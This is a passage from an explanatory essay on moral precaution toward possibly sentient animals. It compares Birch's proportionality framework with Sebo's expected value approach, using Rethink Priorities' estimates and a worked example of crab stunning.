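| Investigation priorities | The suborder that includes king prawns; insect larvae; spiders; snails and their relatives; nematode worms |
| Neither | Plants; single-celled organisms |

Birch's newer approach replaces BAR's single indicator with a broader judgement. The worm *C. elegans* makes trade-offs, so a literal reading of BAR would require protecting nematodes. Under the newer approach, we can also ask how an animal makes the trade-off and whether anything else suggests that it feels.

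Under the second condition, king prawns are not candidates, mainly because so few researchers have studied them, yet farmers raise roughly 200 to 500 billion shrimps and other decapods each year. A lack of research could therefore reduce an animal's protection and give an industry a motive to keep it unstudied. Birch proposes that anyone who wants to farm a candidate or an investigation priority that has no welfare rules should need a licence, and should have to fund independent experts to write a code of good practice, along with any research this required. Drug regulation similarly makes manufacturers pay for trials. The proposal would do little for the prawns already on farms unless governments also applied it to existing businesses.

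### What counts as proportionate

Birch's framework rests on the principle that people should not cause sentient beings gratuitous suffering, whether deliberately or through recklessness or negligence. He thinks every reasonable moral tradition, religious or secular, supports this principle, though they disagree about what animals deserve. Suffering is gratuitous if it comes from an activity that nobody can defend, such as torturing animals for fun, or from a defensible activity carried out without proportionate precautions. He does not say that people must do everything reasonably possible to prevent suffering, because that could mean giving up driving to avoid killing animals on the road, which few people think everyone must do.

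A second principle extends this to uncertain cases. It holds that making a decision that might cause a sentience candidate to suffer, without considering which precautions would be proportionate, is reckless or negligent. Someone who doubts that crabs feel anything is still negligent if he boils them without looking into the matter. Considering precautions may not lead to any being taken. If dust mites turned out to be candidates, people might reasonably decide that no precaution would be proportionate.

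Under the third principle, informed, democratic and inclusive processes should settle what is proportionate. Birch suggests citizens' panels of about 150 randomly chosen people, who would hear from scientists, lawyers, ethicists and interested parties over several days and put each option through four tests:

1. Permissibility in principle: could the measure ever be acceptable, given human rights and the panel's moral values?
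2. Adequacy: does it bring the risk down to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduce it as far as any permissible measure would?
3. Reasonable necessity: does it avoid costs beyond those needed to be adequate?
4. Consistency: does it fit with how society handles comparable risks, and does it avoid creating serious new ones?

Experts would decide whether an animal is a sentience candidate and estimate what each option would achieve. The panel would decide how much risk is acceptable and which burdens are fair. Birch wants this division because experts often build their own values into their advice without noticing. When British scientific advisers urged the government to close schools in March 2020, they implicitly judged that protecting hospitals and vulnerable people outweighed the harm to children. They may have been right, but nobody had authorised them to make that judgement for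 everyone. Elected politicians would still make the law and could reject the panel's advice.

One worry is that the panel consists entirely of humans, many of whom benefit from cheap seafood. Birch would have welfare experts or organisations speak for the animals, but without a vote. Carruthers has claimed that it is not wrong to ignore the suffering of invertebrates, and that most ordinary people would agree. Birch expects panels to prove him wrong. If a panel decided that people may torture octopuses without limit, Birch says he would accept the verdict as public policy but not in his own life. This is a reasonable position for someone designing institutions in a society whose members disagree, though a legitimate decision could still be cruel.

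Birch offers his own proposals for panels to consider. He would ban octopus farming, because octopuses are mostly solitary, injure one another when crowded and need enriched individual tanks that no farm could afford. He would license insect farming, which might be a sustainable source of protein. He doubts that a panel would find it reasonably necessary to ban driving or pesticides, even though both kill vast numbers of insects.

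### The dispute over insects

Insects test the framework because there are so many of them and the evidence is so contested. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, discuss a version of the 2021 criteria in which high or very high confidence on five of the eight counts as strong evidence of sentience. A 2022 review that Birch co-wrote found that the order containing cockroaches and termites and the order containing flies and mosquitoes each meet six criteria. Insects meet seven if the evidence from all of them is combined.

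Fischer and colleagues defend a threshold of five criteria out of eight by citing the history of legal protection for birds. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act from a handful of species to warm-blooded animals in general. The evidence on birds then, mostly from pigeons, would have met only three criteria with high confidence. Researchers had not looked for wound-guarding or trade-offs in birds, and they were not sure that birds had nociceptors. Fischer and colleagues argue that if protecting birds was right on that evidence, a higher standard is demanding enough today, and many insects deserve at least some caution.

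The comparison is less secure than it looks. Lawmakers in 1970 could see without experiments that an injured bird behaves much like an injured mammal. Fischer and colleagues answer that it was far more reasonable then to regard birds as automata, because many psychologists avoided talk of inner experience and many people thought consciousness required a neocortex or language. But this shows what some scientists thought, and the public may have been readier to believe that birds feel pain. People who now praise the decision may also be influenced by later evidence about birds, which does not show that the decision was wise at the time. Because the 1970 law left out birds used in research and farming, where protection would have cost most, it is a good precedent only for taking cheap precautions on modest evidence.

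The biologist Shelley Adamo doubts that insects feel pain. In her commentary on Birch's 2017 paper, she pointed out that an artificial neural network controlling a robotic rat had learned to find a platform in a water maze. Learning of this kind, she argued, therefore does not show that an animal is sentient. Birch replied that he was not entirely sure such networks feel nothing. That is a weak defence to anyone who is sure they feel nothing, but he also argued that an indicator of sentience has to involve weighing harm against other needs, which finding a platform does not require.

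Sceptics can still support precautions, and Fischer and colleagues note that Adamo reports taking them in her own laboratory. The biologists who in 1984 described insects feeding while badly injured also recommended inactivating an insect's nervous system before any damaging procedure, in case it could feel pain. Birch adds that an insect might not feel a crushed leg but still have other unpleasant experiences, so criteria for pain could miss other kinds of suffering.

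### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

No natural fact makes five criteria out of eight the right threshold for precautions. The choice of five would matter less if the criteria were independent pieces of evidence, but the first three overlap. The first two require nociceptors and integrative brain regions, and the third requires pathways connecting them, so any animal that meets the third gets three points for what is largely one finding.

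Fischer and colleagues mention a related objection, that beings we think are not conscious also meet some of the criteria. An unconscious person meets four, having nociceptors, integrative brain regions, pathways between them and a response to painkillers. This example does little to undermine the criteria, because they concern whether a creature can feel, not whether it is feeling something now, and a person under anaesthetic has lost that ability only temporarily. Rats that still protect their wounds after losing much of their brain are a harder case. The count can only show that precautions are worth considering, which is all its defenders claim.

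Fischer and colleagues would refine the count in three ways. Evidence that an ability is absent should weigh against sentience, but a lack of research should not. Stronger indicators and better studies should count for more points. Seeking painkillers when injured might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the available points. Scientists should also consider ancestry instead of assuming that each order is uniform. Nobody has studied nociceptors in fleas, but fleas are close relatives of flies, and every insect checked so far has genes for the relevant nerve channels, so fleas very probably have nociceptors too. In the order that contains bees, most of the evidence comes from fairly large social species, but most members are tiny solitary wasps.

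These changes would make the threshold more informative, but someone would still have to choose the weights and decide how many points are enough. Birch treats this as partly a value judgement, since "irresponsible to ignore" is a moral phrase. An arbitrary line can still be useful, like the minimum age for buying wine, and people can move it as they learn more. Birch has moved his since 2017. The line's exact position makes no difference for octopuses or plants, which are far from it, but it matters for king prawns and insect larvae, which people farm in enormous numbers.

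### Proportionality without probabilities

Yew-Kwang Ng, another commentator on the 2017 proposal, argued that the precautionary principle is an application of a more general rule that we should maximise expected welfare. Treating a sentient animal as unfeeling is usually much worse than the opposite mistake, so even a low probability of sentience justifies protection, and the greater the difference in harm, the lower that probability can be. Birch was sympathetic, but he wanted a principle that people who reject utilitarianism could also accept. He also doubted that anyone could measure a crab's suffering, a fisherman's job and a scientist's paperwork on one scale, and feared that disputes over the figures would delay action indefinitely.

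In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch also rejects a fixed probability threshold for deciding whether a precaution is adequate, because there are no agreed probabilities and no single figure could suit every case. But the panels still need to know how likely suffering is. If two animals are both candidates, and experts think one is probably sentient and the other probably not, it is reasonable to accept more burdensome precautions for the first. Birch therefore has experts describe likelihoods in standard phrases. British intelligence analysts, for example, use "realistic possibility" for roughly 40 to 50 per cent. Birch thinks a minimum of 40 per cent is too demanding, so he would evidently use the phrase for lower probabilities too.

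Birch's method uses only rough probabilities and leaves the final weighing to people instead of a formula. This protects a panel from false precision but makes its mistakes harder to find. If a panel approves an expensive precaution for lobsters and rejects a cheap one for shrimps, nobody can tell whether it thought shrimps were less likely to be sentient, thought their feelings were likely to be weaker, or found them less appealing. The consistency test would require members to explain the difference, but they could give a reason that had not influenced them. Birch allows experts to present cost-benefit calculations to the panel as long as they are not binding, and these would be a useful check on its reasoning.

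### Proportionate precautions in the crab case

Birch considers crabs sentience candidates, so he thinks a seafood processor would be negligent to boil them without considering precautions, even if it is uncertain whether they feel pain. He thinks live boiling without stunning fails any reasonable test, because it risks prolonging and intensifying the suffering of dying when alternatives exist. Researchers found that nervous activity in crustaceans continued for well over a minute during boiling, and sometimes for two and a half minutes. Another team estimated that crabs take about two and a half minutes to become unresponsive.

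A leading commercial stunner caused a seizure-like burst of nervous activity in lobsters and crayfish, which then did not respond to touch for ten minutes to an hour. But stunned crayfish still showed a weaker nervous response when put into boiling water, and an animal that cannot move may still feel. Birch therefore recommends stunning the animal, quickly destroying its nerve centres with a blade or spike, and only then boiling it.

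The adequacy and necessity tests help the processor decide whether the extra step is proportionate. Suppose stunning alone spares each crab 4 of the 5 units of harm, and spiking spares the remaining unit at an additional cost of 0.5.

| Option | Cost for 10,000 crabs | Harm left if crabs are sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Boil alive | None | 50,000 units |
| Stun, then boil | 10,000 units | 10,000 units |
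| Stun, spike, then boil | 15,000 units | None |

Spiking would be an unnecessary burden if a panel considered 10,000 units of possible harm acceptable. Otherwise, stunning alone would be inadequate and spiking would be reasonably necessary. The consistency test supports the stricter standard, since people expect a slaughterhouse to make sure a chicken is unconscious before scalding it, and anyone who wants less for crabs should be able to say why. A processor with no panel to consult can still ask whether it could justify its choice to one.

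If stunning alone cost 4 units per crab, the processor could still use Birch's tests to identify which questions to ask. But a panel might require stunning if it thought crabs probably feel pain, and might not if it thought this only just possible.

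## Sebo: weighing interests by the probability of sentience

Birch leaves a panel to weigh the risk of suffering against the burden of preventing it. Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, would do part of this weighing by arithmetic. In his view, someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that crabs are sentient should give a crab's possible pain 40 per cent of the weight she would give it if she were sure that crabs are sentient.

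### Three principles for uncertain cases

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three ways of treating a being that may or may not be sentient:

- The incautionary principle permits us to treat it as if it feels nothing.
- The precautionary principle requires us to treat it as if it is sentient.
- The expected value principle requires us to multiply our credence that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were, and to give it that much weight.

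The incautionary principle is easy to follow, and nobody who follows it makes sacrifices for creatures that feel nothing. But it treats slight doubt and strong doubt alike. A farmer who is 95 per cent sure that pigs can suffer is still uncertain, so the principle would let him treat a pig as if it felt nothing. He can't be completely certain about his neighbours' experiences either, so on a strict reading he could treat them the same way. A defender could restrict the principle to serious doubt, but would then have to explain why suffering should stop counting altogether once credence in it falls below a certain level.

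Sebo uses the example of plants to argue that we should not ignore small chances of sentience. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in a theory of mind on which plants feel nothing, and 10 per cent confident in one on which they are sentient. He thinks it would be wrong to treat the more likely theory as certain, just as it would be wrong to kill someone because you were 90 per cent confident that morality allowed it.

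The precautionary principle avoids that recklessness, but it also ignores how likely sentience is, which can lead to bad choices when interests conflict. Suppose a vet has one dose of anaesthetic and two injured animals, a dog and a crab. Without the dose, the dog will certainly suffer 4 units of pain. The crab will suffer 5 units if it is sentient, and the vet thinks the probability of that is 0.1. If she follows the precautionary principle, she should treat the crab as sentient and give it the dose. Under the expected value principle, she would multiply the crab's 5 units by 0.1, compare the resulting 0.5 with the dog's 4, and treat the dog, which is surely the better choice. Giving the dose to the crab is the kind of mistake Sebo has in mind when he warns that being too inclusive can lead us to put objects before subjects.

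Sebo concludes that the precautionary and expected value principles are both more plausible than the incautionary one, and that either would require us to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. He accepts that this would make morality more demanding than we thought, and that we would more often be clueless about what it requires. The demands come mostly from the number of animals that people affect. A critic could treat both consequences as evidence against the principles, but it is not obvious why a correct principle should require less of us just because we affect so many animals.

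Other writers had applied expected value to uncertain sentience before Sebo. Simon Knutsson and Christian Munthe's *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* (2017) cites examples going back to 2007 and classifies the approach as a broad kind of precaution, which makes sense because it also involves acting before there is proof.

### How Sebo's precaution differs from Birch's

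Birch and Sebo use the term "precautionary principle" for different rules. Birch's rule requires evidence of sentience. Under the one Sebo examined in 2018, uncertainty is enough, so someone who can't rule out that a fern is sentient must treat it as sentient. Birch does not count plants as sentience candidates.

Birch also asks for proportionate precautions, while Sebo's precautionary principle requires people to give a possibly sentient being's interests the weight they would have if it were certainly sentient. This doesn't make every precaution mandatory. If stunning a crab imposed a burden of 6 units and spared the crab 5 units of harm, a processor could decline to stun crabs even if it assumed that they feel pain.

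### The crab case, calculated

Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, quotes Sebo's formula and calls it a strong version of the view, since Sebo tells us to treat the result as "the amount of moral value that they actually have". She expresses the calculation like this:

Expected value of an action = (probability of sentience × value of the outcome if sentient) + (probability of no sentience × value of the outcome if not sentient)

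Suppose the seafood processor has a credence of 0.4 that crabs are sentient. With the costs and harms given earlier, the expected values are:

- Stun: (0.4 × −10,000) + (0.6 × −10,000) = −10,000
- Boil without stunning: (0.4 × −50,000) + (0.6 × 0) = −20,000

Stunning therefore prevents an expected harm of 0.4 × 5 × 10,000 = 20,000 units at a cost of 10,000, so the processor should stun the crabs. At a credence of 0.1, the expected harm is 5,000 units, so the processor should not. The break-even credence is 1/5, or 0.2, which is the cost of stunning one crab divided by the harm that stunning would spare that crab if it were sentient.

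| Principle | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Incautionary | May boil without stunning | May boil without stunning |
| Precautionary | Must stun | Must stun |
| Expected value | Should stun | Should not stun |

Under the expected value principle, a decision can change when the evidence does, and animals can get less protection than under Birch's consistency test. Suppose again that stunning alone spares each crab 4 of the 5 units, and that spiking spares the last unit for an extra 0.5. At a credence of 0.4, stunning is worth 1.6 units per crab and costs 1, so it is justified. Spiking is worth 0.4 and costs 0.5, so it is not justified, even though people expect a slaughterhouse to take equivalent care with a chicken. Sebo can explain the difference by saying that a chicken is more likely to be sentient.

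The expected harm of 20,000 units is an average of two possible outcomes. If one of these crabs is sentient, the others almost certainly are too, so the harm will be either 50,000 units or nothing. Someone who made 10,000 unrelated decisions, each with its own 40 per cent risk, could expect the results to average out, but the processor cannot, because the 40 per cent risk applies to all the crabs at once.

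The calculation also assumes that equal pains count equally. Someone who agrees with Kagan that some animals have a lower status could multiply each animal's pain by a weight for its status. If a crab's pain counted one-fifth as much as the same pain in a human, the 5 units would shrink to 1, and stunning would break even only if the processor were certain that crabs are sentient. Clatterbuck doubts that anyone can justify such weights. Even if humans matter more than shrimp, she asks whether they matter twice as much or a hundred times as much. People could choose whichever number gave the answer they already wanted. Kagan could reply that differences in agency constrain the choice, but he has no scale that would give one-fifth for a crab.

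### Where the credences come from

Weighing interests by the probability of sentience requires an estimate of that probability from outside the calculation. Muehlhauser made an early systematic attempt to provide such estimates in 2017 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know which animals might benefit from its money. He found no existing theory of consciousness satisfying, so he relied partly on his own intuitions. He concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious, and that insects are unlikely to be. He called his probabilities "very 'made-up'" and said it was unclear what anyone should do based on them.

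Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, has since tried to make such estimates more systematic. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains the method:

1. The team began with estimates that three researchers had made in 2019, and gave each researcher's view equal weight.
2. Reviewers judged from published studies whether each animal has various traits that might indicate sentience. The team turned these judgements into probabilities, so "likely yes" became 75 to 100 per cent and "lean no" became 25 to 50 per cent. "Unknown" counted as zero.
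3. A computer ran 10,000 simulations for each animal. Each run settled at random, using those probabilities, which traits the animal had, and added them up.
4. The team compared the total with the total for human mental processes that can operate unconsciously. If the animal scored higher, its probability of sentience rose, and if it scored lower, the probability fell.

The last step takes account of findings such as blindsight. These are some of the results:

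| Animal | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Chickens | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Octopuses | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Bees | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Carp | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Crabs | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| *C. elegans* | 0.07 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.27 |

The processor needs a single probability of sentience and should use the mean. If you think the best estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, your overall credence should be 0.4. With the crabs' mean of 0.43, stunning avoids about 21,000 units of expected harm, so the processor should stun. Using the median leads to the same decision, but using the 5th percentile would lead the processor not to stun, because the expected harm would be only about 4,000 units.

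These figures depend more on personal opinion than the simulations make it appear. The crabs' mean was 0.434 before the team added the evidence about traits and 0.426 afterwards, so it depends almost entirely on what three people thought in 2019. Those people had not estimated the sentience of carp or salmon, so the team gave these fish the crabs' starting figures. This is partly why the results for carp and crabs are similar, and they provide little evidence about whether fish are more likely than crabs to be sentient.

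### How much a crab could feel

Besides a credence that the animal is sentient, the formula needs the value at stake if it is. For this part, Rethink Priorities estimates "welfare ranges". An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at a given moment. If a human's welfare could vary from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, the chicken's range would be 10 per cent of the human's.

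Nobody can measure how intense a pain is across species, so Rethink Priorities looked for traits that might go with intensity. It made assumptions about what feelings are for, such as helping animals to learn or compare options, reviewed evidence on more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species, and combined the results using several mathematical models. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* gives medians, with a human at 1, of 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.213 for octopuses, 0.071 for bees and 0.023 for crabs. The interval for crabs runs from 0 to 0.414.

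These figures already include the probability of sentience, so a processor who multiplied 0.023 by 0.43 would count the same doubt twice. The choice between median and mean also matters more here. When the estimates give some weight to the number of neurons, the crabs' median is 0.026 but their mean is 0.093, because under some of the models crabs can have fairly intense feelings.

Differences of this size could change the processor's decision. Suppose boiling alive would cause a human 100 units of harm and would take a crab equally far towards the worst it can feel. If a sentient crab's range is 5 per cent of a human's, the harm is 5 units, as in the example. If the range is 1 per cent, the harm is 1 unit, and stunning breaks even only at a credence of 1. If it is 20 per cent, the harm is 20 units, and stunning breaks even at a credence of 0.05.

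The project's latest version is a 2024 book from Oxford University Press, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the basic method has not changed since the original project, though the contributors have explained it better and made its limits clearer. He stands by the project's main result, that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than a human's. This result assumes that only experiences determine how well a life goes. Rethink Priorities thinks dropping the assumption would reduce its figures for animals by about two-thirds at most.

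### A non-negligible chance of mattering

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argues for giving some moral consideration to any being with a realistic, non-negligible chance of mattering. In Examining Ethics' *Jeff Sebo* (2025), an interview about the book, he says that people usually ask whether a being matters but should ask whether it might matter. Earlier generations were confidently wrong about who matters, and he thinks it would be surprising if ours were the first to get it right.

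This changes his earlier question by allowing that a being could matter without being sentient, for example because it can set and pursue goals. Uncertainty about ethics therefore counts as well as uncertainty about science. Suppose someone is sure that sentience is enough for moral standing and has a credence of 0.1 that crabs are sentient. She also thinks that if crabs are not sentient, there is a 0.05 chance that they matter for some other reason. Her credence that crabs matter should then be 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.05), or 0.145.

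The other change is that the threshold determines only whether a being gets any consideration, not how much. Sebo would include every being whose chance of mattering is non-negligible and, other things being equal, give priority to those more likely to matter. At a credence of 0.1, stunning avoids an expected harm of 0.5 units per crab, so the processor should not pay 1 unit per crab for it. But the crabs still count, so if someone invented a stunner that cost 0.3 units per crab, the processor should buy it.

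"Non-negligible" is vague, and any exact line would be somewhat arbitrary. But the line's position matters less if people also weigh interests by probability. If the line were at 0.001, an animal just above it would get about a thousandth of the weight of one that is certainly sentient, so raising the line slightly would make little difference for a single animal, though it would matter more for trillions of them.

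Some people doubt that the tools of risk apply to ethics at all. They argue that we can be unsure how bad a pandemic will be because there is a fact to discover, but if ethics only expresses our deepest values, there is no fact for a moral probability to describe. Sebo replies that people can also be unsure what their deepest values are, or what those values would become after more thought. Giving some weight to a moral view is then a bet on what one will eventually believe. This is a good reply for someone who expects her values to change, but it offers little to someone who is confident that reflection won't alter hers.

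Other critics think that Sebo underestimates the harm of including too many beings. *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds* argues that the risks of being over-inclusive about moral status may outweigh those of being under-inclusive. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) express a related fear in the title of their review of recent books by Birch, Sebo and Webb Keane, *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. The expected value principle is less vulnerable to this objection than the precautionary one because anyone who uses it has to count the downsides of inclusion, which is why it recommended against stunning at a credence of 0.1. But people can easily leave out some downsides, such as diverting attention from human problems.

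### False precision

An obvious objection is that nobody knows enough to justify numbers as precise as 0.426. Rethink Priorities accepts much of this, calling its welfare ranges "placeholders", though the best available, and saying that no one should be very confident in any of them. Its estimates give bees a larger welfare range than salmon, which it finds implausible, but it let that result stand because the team knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it. Rethink Priorities' *Valuing Impacts Across Species* (2024), a plan for further research, adds that any comparison between species depends on controversial and deeply uncertain claims.

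Some of the choices behind the figures are openly arbitrary. The team compared each animal's traits with those of unconscious human processes and raised the resulting ratio to the power of one-quarter, which limits how far the evidence can move the starting estimate. Duffy says one-half or one-sixth would be equally justified. If an animal scored half as much as the unconscious processes, a power of one-quarter would turn the ratio of 0.5 into 0.84, while one-half would turn it into 0.71. The scoring is also crude, because the team mostly counted each trait as present or absent. Many animals can learn to reverse a habit, for instance, but some learn much faster than others.

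The figures also seem inconsistent with the group's own advice. It says there is no good argument for a credence below 0.3 that carp and salmon are sentient, yet the 5th percentile for carp in its simulations is 0.08. For the invertebrates it studied, the lowest credence it considers defensible is 0.01. That is too low to help the processor, because stunning would then avoid only 500 units of expected harm.

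A supporter of expected value can reply that a decision still implies a number when someone refuses to state one. If a processor accepts the costs and harms in the example, tries to minimise expected losses and still boils the crabs without stunning them, he is acting as if his credence were below 0.2. Stating the figure lets other people challenge it. This reply works only against someone who accepts that the decision should follow expected value, since a processor who thinks in terms of duties may have no such figure in mind.

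A better reply is that the processor rarely needs an exact credence, only to know whether it is above or below the break-even point. If stunning cost 0.05 units per crab, the break-even credence would be 0.01, and almost anyone who took the experiments on crabs seriously would agree to stun. For pigs, whose probability of sentience runs from 0.74 to 0.99, the uncertainty would seldom matter. For crabs at 1 unit each, it does matter, because the break-even point of 0.2 lies well inside the published range of 0.08 to 0.85. The calculation then shows the processor what the disagreement is about but does not resolve it. Sebo can avoid some of the delay that Birch feared by acting on a rough figure now and revising it later.

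### When the theories disagree

People's credences also depend heavily on which theory of consciousness they favour. Take three theories, and suppose that crabs have no chance of being conscious if a demanding higher-order theory is true, a 0.3 chance if global workspace theory is true, and a 0.9 chance if Merker's midbrain theory is true. Two researchers could accept all of these figures and still disagree about crabs:

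| | Credence in higher-order theory | Credence in global workspace theory | Credence in midbrain theory | Resulting credence that crabs are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Researcher B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Researcher A reaches 0.39 by adding 0.4 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.9. If both assume that a conscious crab would be sentient, A should stun the crabs and B should not. The numbers are invented, but the problem is real because there is no agreed way to divide one's confidence between theories.

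Sebo's approach at least requires both researchers to give some weight to theories they reject. Researcher B thinks the midbrain theory is probably false, yet half of her credence that crabs are conscious comes from it. If each researcher acted only on the theory they thought most likely, small differences of opinion could produce an even larger difference in treatment than averaging does.

They could also pay for more research, and the formula can estimate how much that research is worth. At a credence of 0.4, the processor will stun and lose 10,000 units. If a perfect test could first show whether crabs are sentient, the processor would stun only if they were, and the expected loss would fall to 0.4 × 10,000, or 4,000 units. The test is therefore worth up to 6,000 units for this one batch of crabs. It is worth 4,000 at a credence of 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 8,000 at the break-even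 credence of 0.2. No perfect test exists, and a weak one would be worth much less. But an industry that boils many such batches has good reason to pay for better evidence, especially when credences are close to the break-even point.

Some people prefer known risks to risks whose probabilities are uncertain. Clatterbuck finds that this attitude favours either helping animals whose sentience is less doubtful or doing more research on the doubtful ones. Someone who felt this way might spend a fixed budget on chickens before crabs, even if the expected values were equal. It is debatable whether this is reasonable, because if crabs are suffering, they suffer no less when the evidence is hard to interpret.

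### Rights that do not come in fractions

The formula fits most easily with utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, because utilitarians already add up benefits and harms. People who think in terms of rights may find it strange, because a person either has a right not to be tortured or does not. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, a being that matters is an end in itself, which others must not use merely as a means. Discounting such a being's claims by the probability that it is sentient, and then letting other people's savings outweigh them, looks like a failure to respect it.

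Part of this objection rests on the mistaken idea, which Sebo's wording encourages, that a credence of 0.4 in crab sentience gives a crab 0.4 of a mind or of a right. The credence measures how much weight we should give, when deciding what to do, to a claim that may not exist. If crabs are sentient, each one has whatever full claim sentience gives it, and otherwise it has no such claim.

People who believe in rights already have to deal with this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a demolition contractor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is inside a building. Anyone inside has a full right not to be killed, and the contractor may not demolish the building without checking. If the chance were one in ten billion, he could go ahead. The probability affects what he must do, but anyone inside would have the same right in both cases.

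But he should not simply multiply. Most people would say that at 10 per cent he has to check even if the delay is very expensive, and that he can't justify not checking by showing that the expected harm of a death was slightly less than the cost of the delay. Someone who thinks sentient crabs have a right not to be boiled while conscious could reason similarly. She might require stunning at a credence of 0.1, even though the expected value principle counts against it, and require nothing once the credence became tiny. Her view would then protect crabs more than Sebo's formula does across much of the disputed range, but she would have to defend her threshold.

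In the podcast interview *Sebo on the Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo discusses both a Kantian and a utilitarian version of the expected value principle, and the problems it faces. A Kantian version might let the probability that a claim exists determine how strong a reason must be to override it. The processor's saving of 1 unit per crab might then be enough to override a claim that is very unlikely to exist, but not one with a 40 per cent chance of existing.

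Other theories limit which gains and losses can be added together. On the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, as Clatterbuck describes it, justice requires that every individual reach a certain threshold of various capacities, and gains to one cannot make up for losses to another. Someone who holds this view could still use a probability to decide how cautious to be with crabs. But they could not weigh the processor's savings against the crabs' pain, as the crab case does, so they would have no break-even credence to calculate.

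## Small probabilities and very large numbers

The number of crabs made no difference to the seafood processor's decision, because ten times as many crabs would have meant ten times the cost of stunning and ten times the possible harm. Numbers matter when someone has to choose between groups of very different sizes, such as a thousand people and a hundred million shrimp.

Insects are so numerous that their interests could outweigh all others. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that there are about 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) insects. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that insects are sentient, and that a sentient insect can feel one-millionth as much as a human. Weighted by that chance, the interests of all insects would equal those of a trillion humans, more than a hundred times the number alive. Anyone who follows Sebo's expected value principle and adds up the results seems bound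 to put insects first.

### The rebugnant conclusion

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) works out what this means for classical utilitarianism. He chose that theory to simplify a complicated subject, and thinks that in practice most people should also give weight to rights and relationships.

He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Imagine a million people whose lives each contain a million units of pleasure. Two million people with 999,999 units each would have nearly twice as much pleasure in total, and many people think that would be better. By the same reasoning, four million people with 999,998 units each would be better still, and so on, until we prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

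Sebo puts insects in place of the enormous human population:

1. Pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself, and pain the only thing that is bad in itself.
2. One world is better than another if it contains a greater total of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels it.
3. We ought to bring about the best world we can.
4. A large enough population of ants with slightly pleasant lives would contain more pleasure in total than a small population of humans with much better lives.
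5. So if we had to choose between these populations, and other things were equal, we ought to bring about the ants.

Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". The fourth step requires that ants have more pleasure than pain, which may be false. Many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth. If their lives are mostly bad, the same principles imply that a world with fewer of them is better. The insect total could still outweigh the human total, but it would count in favour of preventing insect lives instead of creating them.

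Climate change could make the question practical. Warming tends to favour smaller animals, so it might produce a world with more animals and a larger share of small ones. Sebo stresses that this is only a possibility. If it happened, a utilitarian might have to judge the warming mainly by its effects on insects and other small animals, and could call it good or bad only after working out whether their lives were worth living.

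A critic can reject any of the first three steps, but each rejection raises a problem. Someone who denies that pleasure is the only good might say that nobody can compare a human's well-being with an ant's, but must explain how to choose when their interests conflict. Someone who cares about average instead of total well-being must accept that adding a tormented person to a world of people in even worse torment improves it. Someone who denies that we must always bring about the best world can refuse to create the ants, but must still accept that the ant world is better.

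### Pascal's bugging

The rebugnant conclusion assumes that the ants feel pleasure. Sebo's other result doesn't need that assumption. It uses a puzzle that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for $10 and promises to return $20 tomorrow. You should refuse if you think he is less than 50% likely to keep his word. He promises more and more money. You may trust each new promise less, but if the sums grow faster than your trust shrinks, the expected return eventually exceeds $10. It seems absurd that he can get your $10 just by naming a large enough number.

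The same reasoning applies to insects. The expected value of helping a population is the number of animals, multiplied by how much each would gain if it were sentient, multiplied by the probability that it is. As long as the gain and the probability are above zero, a large enough population can make the expected value arbitrarily large, however small they are. Utilitarians who maximise expected value may therefore have to favour helping a vast population that is very unlikely to be sentient over a small one that certainly is. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging" and extends the reasoning to microbes and AI systems, which could be even more numerous than insects.

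He thinks the real test is beings whose chance of sentience may be little more than one in a hundred million, if there are astronomically many of them, rather than animals whose chance is above 10 per cent. Setting the probability at exactly zero would avoid the problem, but he thinks that would be rash because nobody can directly observe another creature's experiences. His candidates include nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*. Each has very few neurons, but an estimate he cites suggests that together they may have a large share of all the neurons on Earth.

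### The yayfly calculation

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, uses an invented insect from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* as an example. In the novel, a character engineers a gnat that feeds on kelp as a larva, then as an adult flies towards the horizon in intense joy for a few hours until it dies. The adult cannot eat or avoid predators, but it is born pregnant, so the population sustains itself.

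Schwitzgebel compares a farm of these yayflies with the life of one human. He calls the pleasure in an average human lifetime one "hedon" and makes these assumptions:

- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that yayflies are sentient.
- If they are, each yayfly experiences one-millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime.
- The resources that sustain one human for a day could instead produce 100 million yayflies, which would weigh about as much as a 100-kilogram person.
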